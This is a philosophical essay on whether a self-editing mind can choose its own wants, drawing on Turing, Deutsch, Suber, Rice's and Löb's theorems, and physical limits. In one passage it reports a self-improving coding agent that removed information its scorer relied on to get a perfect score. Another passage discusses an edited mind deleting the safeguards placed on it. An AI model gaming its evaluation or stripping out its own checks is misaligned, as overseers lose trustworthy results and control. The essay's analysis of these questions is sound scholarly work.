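In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that even love does not need special hardware. Suppose someone is born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part would have communicated with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the right signals and adjusted the chemicals could do the same job, so he concludes that a person with this device could feel love.

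This is convincing about behaviour, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals, but less so about feelings, because some people doubt that the right signals are enough to produce them. Turing quotes Professor Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse. If a want is just a state that disposes an agent to bring something about, a program can have one whether or not it feels anything. Anyone who thinks real wants must involve feelings will need a further argument.

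Deutsch admits that nobody can prove that simulating a human brain is possible until someone does it or has a design that provably works. But he thinks that people who call it impossible should explain what would prevent it.

### Is there enough memory?

A universal machine must have as much memory as its program requires, but every actual machine has a limited amount. Turing says we can imagine adding more whenever it is needed. Deutsch similarly told Patel that human brains can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can extend both.

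A real mind could delete its chess openings to make room for music, but it could not install a program larger than its entire memory unless someone extended that memory. This limit probably rules out few ordinary wants. Every human want fits in a human brain, so a mind with at least as much memory and speed should be able to hold any one of them, though it might not have room for all of them together.

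### Running a want and being moved by it

Suppose the chess-loving mind uses spare memory to simulate someone who loves music. The simulated person wants to hear Friday's concert. The mind knows this but still goes to the chess club. It is running a program that has the want, but the want does not affect what the mind does.

Turing relies on the same distinction when he describes a machine that imitates a person. People are bad at arithmetic, so the machine would make mistakes on purpose, even though it could do the arithmetic correctly.

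Human beings show that being able to run any program is not enough to let a mind choose its wants. Like Turing's clerk, a person can carry out any program with a rule book, a pencil and enough paper. So a drinker could, with great patience, work through the program of a mind that has no interest in alcohol. She would still want a drink at the end, because running the program doesn't let her rewrite the states that make her drink.

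Conversely, a mind could have some write access without being universal. A simple toy might be able to switch between wanting chess and wanting music, but have no way to want anything else. The second answer requires both, because write access lets a mind put a new want in control of its behaviour, and universality gives it more wants to choose from.

The table of wants in the program above is a list of words and numbers, and it affects behaviour only because line 6 uses it. Turing makes a similar point about a machine that learns from a teacher. The teacher tells it, "Do your homework now." The machine records that the teacher said this, combines it with an earlier record that everything the teacher says is true, and classes the command as well established. It then starts its homework, but only because its builders designed it to carry out any command in that class.

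A mind with full write access can make this connection itself by installing the music lover's program in the part that controls its actions, instead of running it as a simulation. But it has to decide how much of itself to replace. If it replaces everything, the result will certainly want music but may no longer be the same mind.

The six-line program avoids this problem because it keeps its wants in a table, so it can change a want by changing a single word. Suber points out that a machine's deep structure can be a consequence of its code without being explicit in it. A love of chess might be spread across thousands of lines that also make the mind patient and competitive. There might then be no way to replace it with a love of music without changing anything else. So even if the mind could acquire any want, it might not be able to do so and keep the rest of its character.

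### Fixed rules and changing rules

Turing asks how a machine can learn new rules if its rules must already describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it and however it changes. He answers that those complete rules never change, and that learning changes other rules, which are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and valid only for a time. He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

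In the six-line program, the contents of line 1 can change, but the meanings of "if" and "run" stay the same. Similarly, Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws without changing the Constitution.

But Americans can also amend the Constitution, including the article that explains how to amend it. Suber takes Turing to be suggesting that changes this deep might be paradoxical after all. Suber disagrees, and cites his book on the subject, *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990).

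Such a change might look paradoxical, as would a change to a constitution's own amendment rule. If a constitution lets parliament change any clause by a two-thirds vote, including that clause itself, parliament can vote by two thirds to require a three-quarters vote in future. The new clause gets its authority from the old one, yet contradicts it. One way to resolve the paradox is to notice that the two clauses never apply at the same time, since the old one governs the vote that replaces it and the new one governs every vote after that.

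A mind can change its rules for editing in the same way. Line 3 of the program makes it wait for three evenings without an opponent before giving up chess. If another line let the program edit line 3, it could change the three to thirty.

Suber compares humans to Canadians before 1982, who had to ask the British Parliament to amend their constitution. When Canadians gained the power to amend it themselves, they spoke of becoming sovereign in their own country. Suber thinks that a being with deep and precise control over its own code would gain similar independence.

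A rule that the mind could not repeal would limit that independence. Suber discusses Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids robots from injuring human beings. A robot that could revise all its code could remove these laws. If its makers had prevented it from repealing them, the robot would not have full write access.

Some rules have to stay fixed. A country can amend its constitution many times, but it still needs officials who follow the current version. Similarly, a program needs hardware that carries out its instructions. But a rule such as "carry out the next instruction" does not determine whether a mind wants to play chess or music, so Turing's puzzle does not show that any particular want must be permanent.

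### Which program will the mind install?

If we know that a machine is universal, we know which programs it could run, but not which one it will run. When a mind edits itself, its current program determines what it installs.

Suppose two minds have the same universal hardware. One runs the six-line program, and the other runs a version in which line 3 is an instruction never to change line 1. Both machines can run a music lover's program, but the second mind will love chess for as long as it exists. In McCarthy's sense of "can", it can love music, but its own program will never send the commands that would make it do so.

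Deutsch gave Patel the example of his friend Brett Hall, who has often said he would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but Deutsch expects that he never will, because he does not want it enough to go through the process. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move abroad and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. If Hall could install Mandarin as easily as a computer installs a program, his mild wish would probably be enough, but someone with no wish to speak Mandarin would still have no reason to install it.

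A mind might reach some wants only in stages. Suber describes a machine that edits itself to satisfy one desire and, as a side effect, acquires another. It then edits itself to satisfy the new desire and acquires a third. He calls this "desire surfing" and sees no reason why it should ever stop, or why the machine's earlier selves would have approved of every desire it acquires. A mind could therefore end up with a want that it would refuse to install today. But being able to run any program does not guarantee that a series of edits leads from every want to every other, and the mind that never changes line 1 cannot begin such a series.

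David Deutsch says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", as quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He compares this with science. In his view, scientists notice a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise and test their guesses, rather than extracting theories from data. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he applies this to goals, arguing that objectives are ideas like any others and that a thinking mind creates and improves them as it goes along.

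Deutsch contrasts such a mind with a chess engine. Programmers have improved chess engines by making them focus ever more narrowly on moves likely to achieve a fixed goal. A person can learn to win at chess, but can also refuse to play, abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. He thinks that deliberately creating an artificial person who could not help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child to be unable to choose their own path in life.

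His main argument against fixed rewards is that they prevent a mind from finding better goals. If the mind judges every idea by whether it will bring the reward, it cannot discover that the reward was not worth pursuing. He makes a similar point about lifelong ambitions in the interview, where he says that someone who makes all their short-term goals serve one long-term goal may not find out that goal was a mistake until it is too late.

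Deutsch also appeals to prehistory. He believes that early humans were capable of innovation for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress, because their societies trained everyone to seek rewards for conformity and avoid punishment. This is speculative, since we know very little about how those societies raised their children. The writer Matt Ridley emphasises the effect of population size on progress. Deutsch accepts that it matters but thinks it has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens compared with the rest of the world at the time.

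Deutsch makes a good case that a mind can treat its goals as open to criticism, and he thinks no idea should be exempt. But this does not stop Strawson's regress, because a player who gives up a winning move for an interesting one must already care about what is interesting.

Deutsch's view also requires more than universality. The mind that never changes line 1 can run any program, but he would presumably deny that it is a person. It lacks the willingness to question its love of chess, and no theorem about computers guarantees that a universal machine will have that willingness.

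*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code to become better at programming. It could change its tools and how it organised its work, but not its underlying language model. Its code is in Python, a universal language, so in principle it could build any program. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system could not change these tests, which defined success, or the procedure for selecting which versions to develop further. In a side experiment with a different measure, one version removed information that the scoring method relied on and got a perfect score without solving the problem. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that can also rewrite its method of improving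 itself, but still cannot change how the researchers evaluate it.

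## Could the mind know what an edit to itself would do?

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version of its code on programming problems, because reading a change is not enough to tell whether it will help. A mind that edits its wants has a similar difficulty. Even if it can read its own program perfectly, which physics may not allow, it may not know what a new program will make it want.

Anyone can see what changing "chess" to "music" in the six-line program will do. But if a mind's love of chess is spread across thousands of lines, it may be very hard to work out what changing one of them will do.

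### Precise tools and imprecise knowledge

Suber expects precise tools for changing a mind to arrive long before precise knowledge of how to use them, because manipulating the parts of a brain is easier than understanding the brain. A machine could probably work out fairly quickly how to enlarge its memory or lengthen its attention span. But he thinks learning to make funnier jokes would take a great deal of trial and error, which would be about as dangerous as trial and error in brain surgery. One misplaced parenthesis could leave the machine unable to understand the damage, let alone repair it.

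A mind can have write access to its own states while knowing very little about what its edits will do, just as a child can press any key on a piano without being able to play a given tune. One could object that a mind cannot change its wants until it knows which changes produce which wants, so it must gain the power and the knowledge together. That is true only of the power to give itself a particular want.

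### No general test for what a program will want

Some of this ignorance would remain no matter how long the mind studied itself. The best-known limit is the halting problem, which goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.

Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any given program will stop. We could then write a program D that uses Kleene's method to get its own text and runs H on it. D then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Suber adds that a machine could not even change itself into a being that could solve the problem.

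The same limit applies to wants. Take any program P, and imagine a mind that follows this rule:

> Love chess, and run P in the background. If P ever stops, love music instead.

Suppose a mind loves chess and is running a program, P. If P stops, the mind will come to love music instead; otherwise it never will. If we had a general method for predicting whether any such mind would ever love music, we could use it to tell whether any program would stop, and no general method can do that. The mind might read every line of P and still not know whether it will love chess forever. So a mind can be unsure where its present wants will lead, as well as what a new program would do.

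In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. If loving music is a disposition to do certain things, it is a property of this kind. The mind can check whether line 1 contains the word "music", because that is a fact about the program's text, but this does not settle what the program will do.

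Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but the mind can still find out what particular programs do. It could install only programs simple enough to check. It could also copy code from someone who has loved music for years. That person's history would be good evidence of what the code does, so the mind wouldn't have to deduce it from the text. The evidence would not be perfect, since the same code might behave differently in a less patient mind.

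A real computer has limited memory, so without outside interference, its program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, someone could wait to see which happens. But even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so waiting is rarely practical.

### An edit that is good only if the mind rejects it

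Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply these ideas to programs that use an automatic checker to accept or reject changes to themselves. Ideally, the checker would accept only real improvements and never reject one. It could meet the first goal by rejecting every change, or the second by accepting every change, but Moser and colleagues prove that no checker that always reaches a verdict can meet both for all programs.

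Their proof constructs an edit that defeats the checker. Suppose the chess lover wants to love music, and will accept an edit only if its checker predicts that the edit will have this result. Someone offers it code that does the following:

1. Get its own text.
2. Run the mind's checker on that text.
3. If the checker accepts, love stamp collecting. If the checker rejects, love music.

If the checker accepts this code, the mind ends up collecting stamps. If the checker rejects it, the mind turns down code that would have made it love music.

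The problem remains even if the mind only has to find one good edit on a list, because whoever writes the list can include an edit designed to defeat the search. Using random numbers does not help either. If a randomized checker was wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could replace it by working through all the possible random choices and taking the more likely verdict. Keeping the checker secret makes an edit that defeats it harder to write, but such an edit still exists.

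Moser and colleagues exempt checkers that consult a human, because such a checker is not a program that always reaches a verdict. But anyone who gives the second answer thinks human minds are computations too, so for them a checker that consults a reliable human adviser may just be a larger program with the same limit.

The mind can avoid the problem by checking only what an edit does within a fixed time. It could take a short list of edits, run each one for a million steps, and accept the first that does better than its present program. The troublesome edit cannot defeat this test, because it would have to run the whole test inside itself and would run out of time.

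However, the mind then learns nothing about what happens after a million steps. Moser and colleagues describe a series of edits that exploits this gap. With ten tasks, the original program can do them all, but only after the time limit. Each edit makes the program do one more task quickly and stop doing another altogether:

| Edits accepted | Tasks done within the time limit | Tasks done eventually |
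|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The program does better on the test after every edit, but it can do fewer and fewer tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit. A mind that tried out each new want for a week would also miss effects that take longer to appear. For example, a love of music might take a month to turn into contempt for everyone who does not share it.

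### Doing the opposite of a forecast

The mind might also want to know in advance whether it will go through with an edit. Suppose a machine predicts whether the chess lover will keep chess or switch to music, and shows it the prediction before it decides. If the chess lover does the opposite of whatever prediction it sees, the machine cannot show it a correct one.

This rules out a forecaster that always gives a definite answer, lets the mind see it before deciding, and is right about every mind, including those that do the opposite of what is forecast. It does not rule out determinism, because the mind's rule fixes what it will do after each forecast. Someone who knows the rule and the forecast can predict the decision perfectly, as long as she doesn't reveal her prediction to the mind.

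Other minds may be able to foresee their own decisions. A mind that always does what it forecasts will be right whether it forecasts keeping or dropping its desire to play chess. A mind with strong reasons to keep that desire might ignore its forecast, and then it would also be right if it had forecast keeping the desire.

If the contrary mind tried to forecast its own decision by simulating itself, the simulated mind would first have to do the same, and so on without end. The mind would never get a forecast to defy, and would have to stop simulating before it could decide anything.

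The forecast could also involve chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about how likely a program is to do something, even when the program itself consults the device. The device may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. Suppose a "liar" program queries the device about whether it is more than 50% likely to choose music, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Always answering yes would make the probability zero, and always answering no would make it 100%, so either answer would be wrong. The device can be consistent only by answering yes or no with equal chance, which makes the probability exactly 50%.

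So a consistent forecast exists, but it does not reveal what the liar will choose. The researcher Abram Demski also notes in *Seeking Collaborators* that such devices do not seem feasible in our universe.

### What Gödel's theorem limits

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, could be listed by a program, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some true statements about numbers can't be proved from it. One of these statements expresses the claim that the axioms are consistent.

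In one online discussion about self-modifying machines, a participant argued that complete control over one's own code would contradict Gödel's theorem. He added that information theory limits an intelligent agent to "typical" changes, a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Others replied that a simple program can overwrite its own code with any value, replace itself with a random string, or copy the code of the next agent it meets.

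The first participant answered that a program that merely overwrites itself is hardly an intelligent agent, and that replacing oneself with random code is like setting oneself on fire. He claimed that an agent would never be in a state that led it to make certain edits, though he admitted he could not prove this. He did not think Gödel's theorem would block any particular edit.

His opponents were right that Gödel's theorem limits what a mind can prove, not what it can write. A mind can write any text that fits in its memory, even if it cannot prove anything about the text's effects.

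The claim about typical changes is more plausible, but it concerns which edits are likely. Most strings of symbols are not working programs, and a mind that wants to go on playing chess or hearing music has good reason not to install them. If it overwrote a thousand bits of its code at random, it would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of producing any particular program. So the mind could make countless edits that it almost certainly never will. This follows from its present wants and the number of possible programs, not from Gödel's theorem.

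### Trusting the next version

Limits on proof matter to a mind that refuses to edit itself until it has proved that the edit is safe, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement X, if the mind can prove "if X is provable from the mind's own axioms, then X is true", it can already prove X.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a program can use its own text:

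1. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then X is true."
2. If S is provable, the mind can check the proof and so prove that S is provable. From this and S itself, it can prove X. The mind can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if S is provable, then X is provable."
3. We are assuming that the mind can prove "if X is provable, then X is true." Together with step 2, this lets it prove "if S is provable, then X is true."
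4. That sentence is S, so S is provable.
5. The mind can therefore prove that S is provable and, by step 3, that X is true.

So the mind cannot prove, for every statement X, that if it proves X, then X is true. If it could, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's result about consistency is the special case in which X is a contradiction.

Suppose the chess lover wants never to harm its friends, and is considering replacing itself with a faster version that acts only after proving an action harmless. It cannot check all the new version's future actions one by one, so it looks for a general proof that whatever the new version proves harmless really is harmless. But if both versions use the same axioms, Löb's theorem implies that a mind with such a proof could prove every action harmless, including the harmful ones.

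The mind could trust a new version that used weaker axioms, but that version could trust only a successor with still weaker axioms, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were studying "tiling" agents, whose properties repeat from one version to the next.

A mind faces this obstacle even if it doesn't edit itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the edit is sound. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly treats an agent's future self as another part of its environment. A mind that insisted on proof that its reasoning is sound would therefore have no better grounds for trusting its future self if it made no edit.

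The same problem can arise with belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered another partial solution by constructing two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests a different partial solution, which is to let the new agent think but not act. For a self-editing mind, that could mean forbidding it to rewrite some of its code, which would make trust easier but take away the mind's full write access.

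In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change raises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Moser and colleagues note that such a machine never accepts a bad change if its proofs are sound. But it must miss infinitely many good ones, because no program can list all the real improvements, though one can list all the provable ones.

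Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to an agent that reasons with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this difference to prove several results about agents that maximise expected utility. An agent trusts a later version of itself, in their sense, if it would not prefer to modify that version given the chance. They show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers editing itself over the best action that leaves it unchanged. In their most realistic result, the agent does not need to know what it will do later, only that it will use the same rule to decide.

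The assumptions are strong. Each edit can change the agent's response to only one situation, and it must have exactly the same consequences as the behaviour it produces. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also suspect that an agent can never learn how good a permanent edit is, because some of its consequences are always still to come.

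In *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes a later paper that treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This seems closer to how wants change in practice, since going next door to hear an orchestra could also change the chess lover's wants.

A mind that reasons about proofs of its own actions has a further problem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses what an agent should do when shown a proof that it will take a certain action. If the agent always complies, it might take a bad action because of a proof that is correct only because the agent complies. If it is willing to defy the proof, it runs into other paradoxes.

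For most purposes, a mind can avoid the Löbian obstacle by accepting evidence that falls short of proof. People trust their future selves because of experience, and a mind could do the same after a few successful edits, though it would sometimes be wrong, as people are.

### Surfing from one want to the next

Even small errors could take the mind far from its original wants through desire surfing, in which each edit produces the want that prompts the next. Suber gives examples of edits that change a machine's wants. One machine looks for the secret of joy and decides that tranquillity is better, which he regards as learning. Another hopes to become less narcissistic but ends up wanting to advance its own interests, even through violence. A third botches an attempt to cure its migraines, and still finds the migraines unbearable but cannot stop doing the things that bring them on.

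Suber does not think others should prevent desire surfing that harms nobody else, as long as the machine consents to each step. Many sane adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. The consent has to come before the edit, because if someone else makes you vile and makes you like it, your approval afterwards does not excuse them.

In a note, he allows an exception when a want arises only from the machine's unskilled editing of itself, because consent based on that want might rest on a mistake. This exception could cover many cases, since almost any consent after the first in desire surfing could be doubted for the same reason.

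### Copies, time limits and reversal

A mind could make edits safer by first saving a copy of itself, which someone could restore if an edit went wrong. But the edited mind may be pleased with the result. Suber compares restoring the copy against the edited mind's will to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim. He suggests that the mind write a living will beforehand, stating clearly what would count as a botched edit.

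The mind could also try the edit on a copy and watch what happens. But the copy might have its own view about whether it should continue to exist. Suber imagines an original called Hal 1.0 and a modified copy called Hal 1.1, each of which wants to erase the other. Erasing either might amount to murder, even if the test was only meant to show whether the mind would enjoy music.

Putting a time limit on the edit avoids having two minds. The chess lover could love music for a month and then change back automatically. Changing back would not undo any harm it did to others during the month, so Suber suggests experimenting only when the mind has no important work or cannot hurt anyone. Odysseus took a similar precaution when he had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the sirens.

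These measures test an edit instead of predicting its effects, so they show only what happens during the trial. They also depend on the edited mind leaving them in place. If the chess lover comes to love music and still has full write access, it can delete the timer before the month is over. It could prevent this before the edit by putting the timer where no later version can reach it, but it would then give up some of its write access. Giving old copies a veto over new edits has a similar weakness. If every version gets a vote, the new versions may eventually outnumber the old ones.

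A mind that reverses the edit learns little from its month with music unless it remembers that month. But if it keeps the memory, it is no longer quite the mind that made the copy, and the memory might make it want to return to the edited state.

### Did the mind choose the want it got?

The machine with migraines chose to edit itself to get rid of them, so it did not choose to cultivate them. In the same way, a person who takes a drug for her heart and develops a craving for sweets did not choose the craving, though she may be responsible for taking the risk if she knew about it.

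Choosing a want can't require foreseeing everything about it, though. Henry, who decided to become a cyclist, did not foresee that he would want spare inner tubes. But that want makes sense as part of the life he chose, and he would probably not be surprised to learn that cyclists want them. The machine's new habit is not connected in this way to its reason for making the edit.

Some edits fall between these two cases because the mind only partly understands them. Suppose the chess lover installs code that it expects, on good evidence, to make it love music, and finds that it now loves only slow music played at night. It chose to love music, though not in this form. If it had picked the code at random, as Peer let a program choose his passions, it would have chosen only to take a chance.

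The mind can also choose a want after the fact. If it examines its new taste for slow music and decides not to delete it, it has some claim to have chosen that taste. That claim is most convincing when the mind judges the taste by wants it had before the edit. If the edit also changed those wants, the mind is judging the result by standards that came from the same accident.

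## What do the laws of physics rule out?

A mind has to keep any new want in a brain, a computer or some other physical thing. According to the third answer, this is the only restriction, so the mind can make any change to itself that the laws of nature allow.

### Whatever no law forbids

In the interview *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), David Deutsch says that "any transformation that is physically possible can be brought about." He adds that this requires knowledge, by which he means information without which the transformation would not happen. Stars form without any knowledge, but replacing a love of chess with a love of music would take a great deal. On this view, a mind that doesn't know which edit would make it love music can find out, unless a law of physics prevents it.

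Deutsch and his colleague Chiara Marletto are trying to restate physics as a list of which transformations are possible and which are not, an approach they call constructor theory. One of Deutsch's examples is that a Tesla cannot travel at 1.1 times the speed of light, whatever anyone adds to it. He also insists on counting everything a transformation uses. Charging a Tesla changes both the car and a supply of electricity, so it cannot be done to the car alone. Similarly, a mind that needs extra memory for its love of music changes both itself and the memory it takes over.

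One objection is that the principle is close to a truism. If "physically possible" means that no law forbids a change, and "can" means the same, then the principle amounts to "the mind can do what it can do." Deutsch could reply that the principle rules out a want that no law forbids but that nobody could ever produce, however much they knew. But if everyone always failed to produce some want, we might conclude that an undiscovered law forbids it. Deutsch admits that he and his colleagues are not yet clear what it means for a transformation to be impossible. The chess lover therefore learns very little from the principle until someone lists the forbidden changes.

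The principle also concerns what anyone can do to a system, and a mind may be unable to do to itself what an outsider could. This difference matters most for read access.

### A record smaller than the thing it describes

Seth Lloyd of MIT explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that *m* two-position switches have 2ᵐ possible settings and can store *m* bits. Suppose a mind consists of *n* switches and uses *k* of them to record what it finds out about itself. The whole mind has 2ⁿ possible states, and the record has 2ᵏ possible settings. If *k* is smaller than *n*, at least two states of the mind must share the same record setting. On average, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states share each setting, which is about a thousand even if the mind uses all but ten of its switches for the record.

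Adding memory does not solve this, because the new switches are also part of the mind. An outsider with enough memory could record the state of every switch. But if she gave the mind her record, the mind would need more switches to store it, and the record would not cover those.

The counting argument shows only that no record can distinguish every state the mind might be in. The mind can still read any switch it likes. It can read a thousand, use what it learns, and then reuse the same space for notes on the next thousand. A record can also be much shorter than the thing it describes if that thing follows a pattern. For example, "the first million switches are off" takes far less than a million bits to store. Kleene's method works because a program's text can follow such a pattern.

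Counting states does not help if physical quantities vary continuously, as they do in classical physics, because a single pointer on a dial then has infinitely many positions, just as a roomful of pointers does. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a finite number of states. He argued that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. His argument covers both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part.

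*Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) gives the central step. The observer is part of the whole system, and it cannot tell apart two states of the whole in which its own state is the same. For example, suppose that two possible states of the chess lover differ only in the position of one atom in its casing. Its memory and thoughts are the same in both, so it could not tell which state it is in. If it examined the atom, its thoughts would then differ between the two states, but there would still be other pairs of states that it could not tell apart.

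Some applications of this theorem are disputed. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* argues that one of the theorem's conditions fails for some quantum measurements, so an observer could distinguish more from inside than Breuer thought. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) mentions other challenges to using such theorems to rule out self-measurement, so it takes "a system cannot measure itself" as an axiom. These disputes do not affect the counting argument for a mind made of switches.

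If the mind always misses some details of its own state, that slightly supports Christian List's argument for free will under determinism, which requires that an agent's physical state can vary without changing its thoughts. The mind can look up any one of these details, but not all of them at once.

### Questions about its own answers

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derived another limit from what observing, predicting and remembering have in common. In each case, someone sets up a device to answer a yes-or-no question about the world, and the device gives an answer. Wolpert calls such a device an inference device. It infers a quantity if, for every question of the form "Does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees a correct answer. For example, a thermometer and its reader infer the temperature if they can answer "Is it 20 degrees?", "Is it 21 degrees?"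 and so on without error.

No device can infer its own answers. If someone asks it "Will your answer to this question be no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. The contrary mind that defied its forecasts had a similar problem, but this one arises even if the device isn't contrary.

The mind might try to avoid this by having two monitors that watch each other. Suppose we can set up each monitor in any way, independently of the other. We set A to predict whether B's answer will be yes, and B to predict whether A's answer will be no. If both are right, A's answer is yes exactly when B's is yes, and B's answer is yes exactly when A's is no. That is impossible, so at least one monitor must be wrong.

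These results do not depend on the laws of physics, so they would apply to any mind in any universe. Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that they would hold in a finite classical universe without chaos. They would hold even if the devices could send signals faster than light or compute things that no ordinary computer can.

Wolpert also proves that no device can control itself, but this does not rule out a mind that sets its love of chess to whatever strength it likes. In his sense, a device controls a quantity only if it can force the quantity to take any value and also answer questions about it correctly. A device cannot control itself in this sense because it would have to be right about the answer it is giving.

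Wolpert says that a device "semi-controls" a quantity if it can force the quantity to take any value, even if it does not know which value it has forced. The term fits a mind that can install any want but does not know which code produces which want.

Wolpert says that the limits he proved are often irrelevant in practice, because people seldom need one device to answer every question. For any particular quantity, there could be a device that infers it. His theorems don't prevent the chess lover from having a reliable monitor of how much it loves chess.

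### Why the mind cannot copy a quantum state

Quantum mechanics also imposes limits. An electron's spin can be up, down, or a combination of the two, which physicists write as *a*(up) + *b*(down). If *a* and *b* are real numbers, the probability of measuring the spin as up is *a*², and the probability of measuring it as down is *b*². After a standard measurement, the spin is either up or down, and the electron's state no longer depends on *a* and *b*.

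*Is the Quantum State (an) Observable?* (Busch, 1996) reviews proofs that nobody can determine the state of a single quantum system. *Bounded information as a foundation for quantum theory* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and calculates that a measurement on a system with *N* distinct states yields log₂ *N* bits. Measuring an electron's spin therefore yields one bit, although *a* and *b* could have had any of infinitely many values.

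If the mind could copy the electron's state a thousand times, it could measure all the copies and estimate *a* and *b* from the results. The no-cloning theorem rules this out. Suppose a copying machine turns (up, blank) into (up, up), and (down, blank) into (down, down). In quantum mechanics, a machine's effect on a combination is the combination of its effects on the parts. So, leaving out the numbers that keep the probabilities right, the machine does this to an equal mixture:

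(up + down, blank) → (up, up) + (down, down)

Two real copies would instead be:

(up + down)(up + down) = (up, up) + (up, down) + (down, up) + (down, down)

When measured, the two spins that come out of the machine always match, whereas two independent copies would disagree half the time. The machine therefore cannot copy an unknown combination.

A device can copy the states "up" and "down" correctly, and copying an ordinary computer memory requires nothing more, because it stores only zeros and ones. A mind with such a memory can save a copy of itself before an edit. If its love of chess depended on an unknown quantum state, it could not make that backup.

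Looking at a state can also change it. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) notes that a system has to interact with a part of itself to measure it, and that this interaction at least partly destroys the part's original state. In classical physics, the disturbance could in principle be as small as one liked, but quantum mechanics sets a minimum.

### What full access can mean

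None of this prevents a mind from reading its own wants. Lloyd points out that a conventional computer uses billions of electrons to store a single bit. To read the bit, the mind only has to find out whether it is 0 or 1, not what each electron is doing. Disturbing a few of the electrons will not normally change the bit.

So "full access" can mean that the mind can find out and change any state that affects what it thinks, wants or does, but not that it has a complete record of its physical state at one moment. The chess lover can have full access in the first, weaker sense, since its love of chess clearly affects what it does.

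The boundary between physical states that matter for thought and those that don't is not perfectly sharp. When the mind's reasons for chess and for music are evenly balanced, one electron might determine which it chooses. That electron then matters, but the mind cannot pick it out from all the others beforehand.

Some philosophers of physics draw a similar distinction, between knowing one's own condition and assigning oneself a quantum state. In QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum state expresses an agent's own expectations. *French on London and Bauer, and QBism* (2025) argues that an agent can introspect without assigning itself a quantum state, a step that would require a mathematical model of its own mind. In another interpretation, relational quantum mechanics, a system has a state only relative to some other system. *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics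 Exhibit?* (2025) argues that the orthodox version of this view seems to imply that observers can know nothing about their own condition. A modified version lets an observer know her condition without assigning herself a quantum state. This seems to favour the modified version, since people usually know when they are hungry.

### The energy it takes to forget

Physics also limits write access. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat:

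E = *k*T ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins (about 27 °C), the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, according to *Dissipative Learning* (2026).

Suppose the chess lover rewrites 10¹⁵ bits of itself, or 125 terabytes, and loses the old contents. Under Landauer's limit, this takes at least 10¹⁵ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 3 microjoules. A one-watt lamp uses that much energy in three millionths of a second. Real computers use far more because of how people build them.

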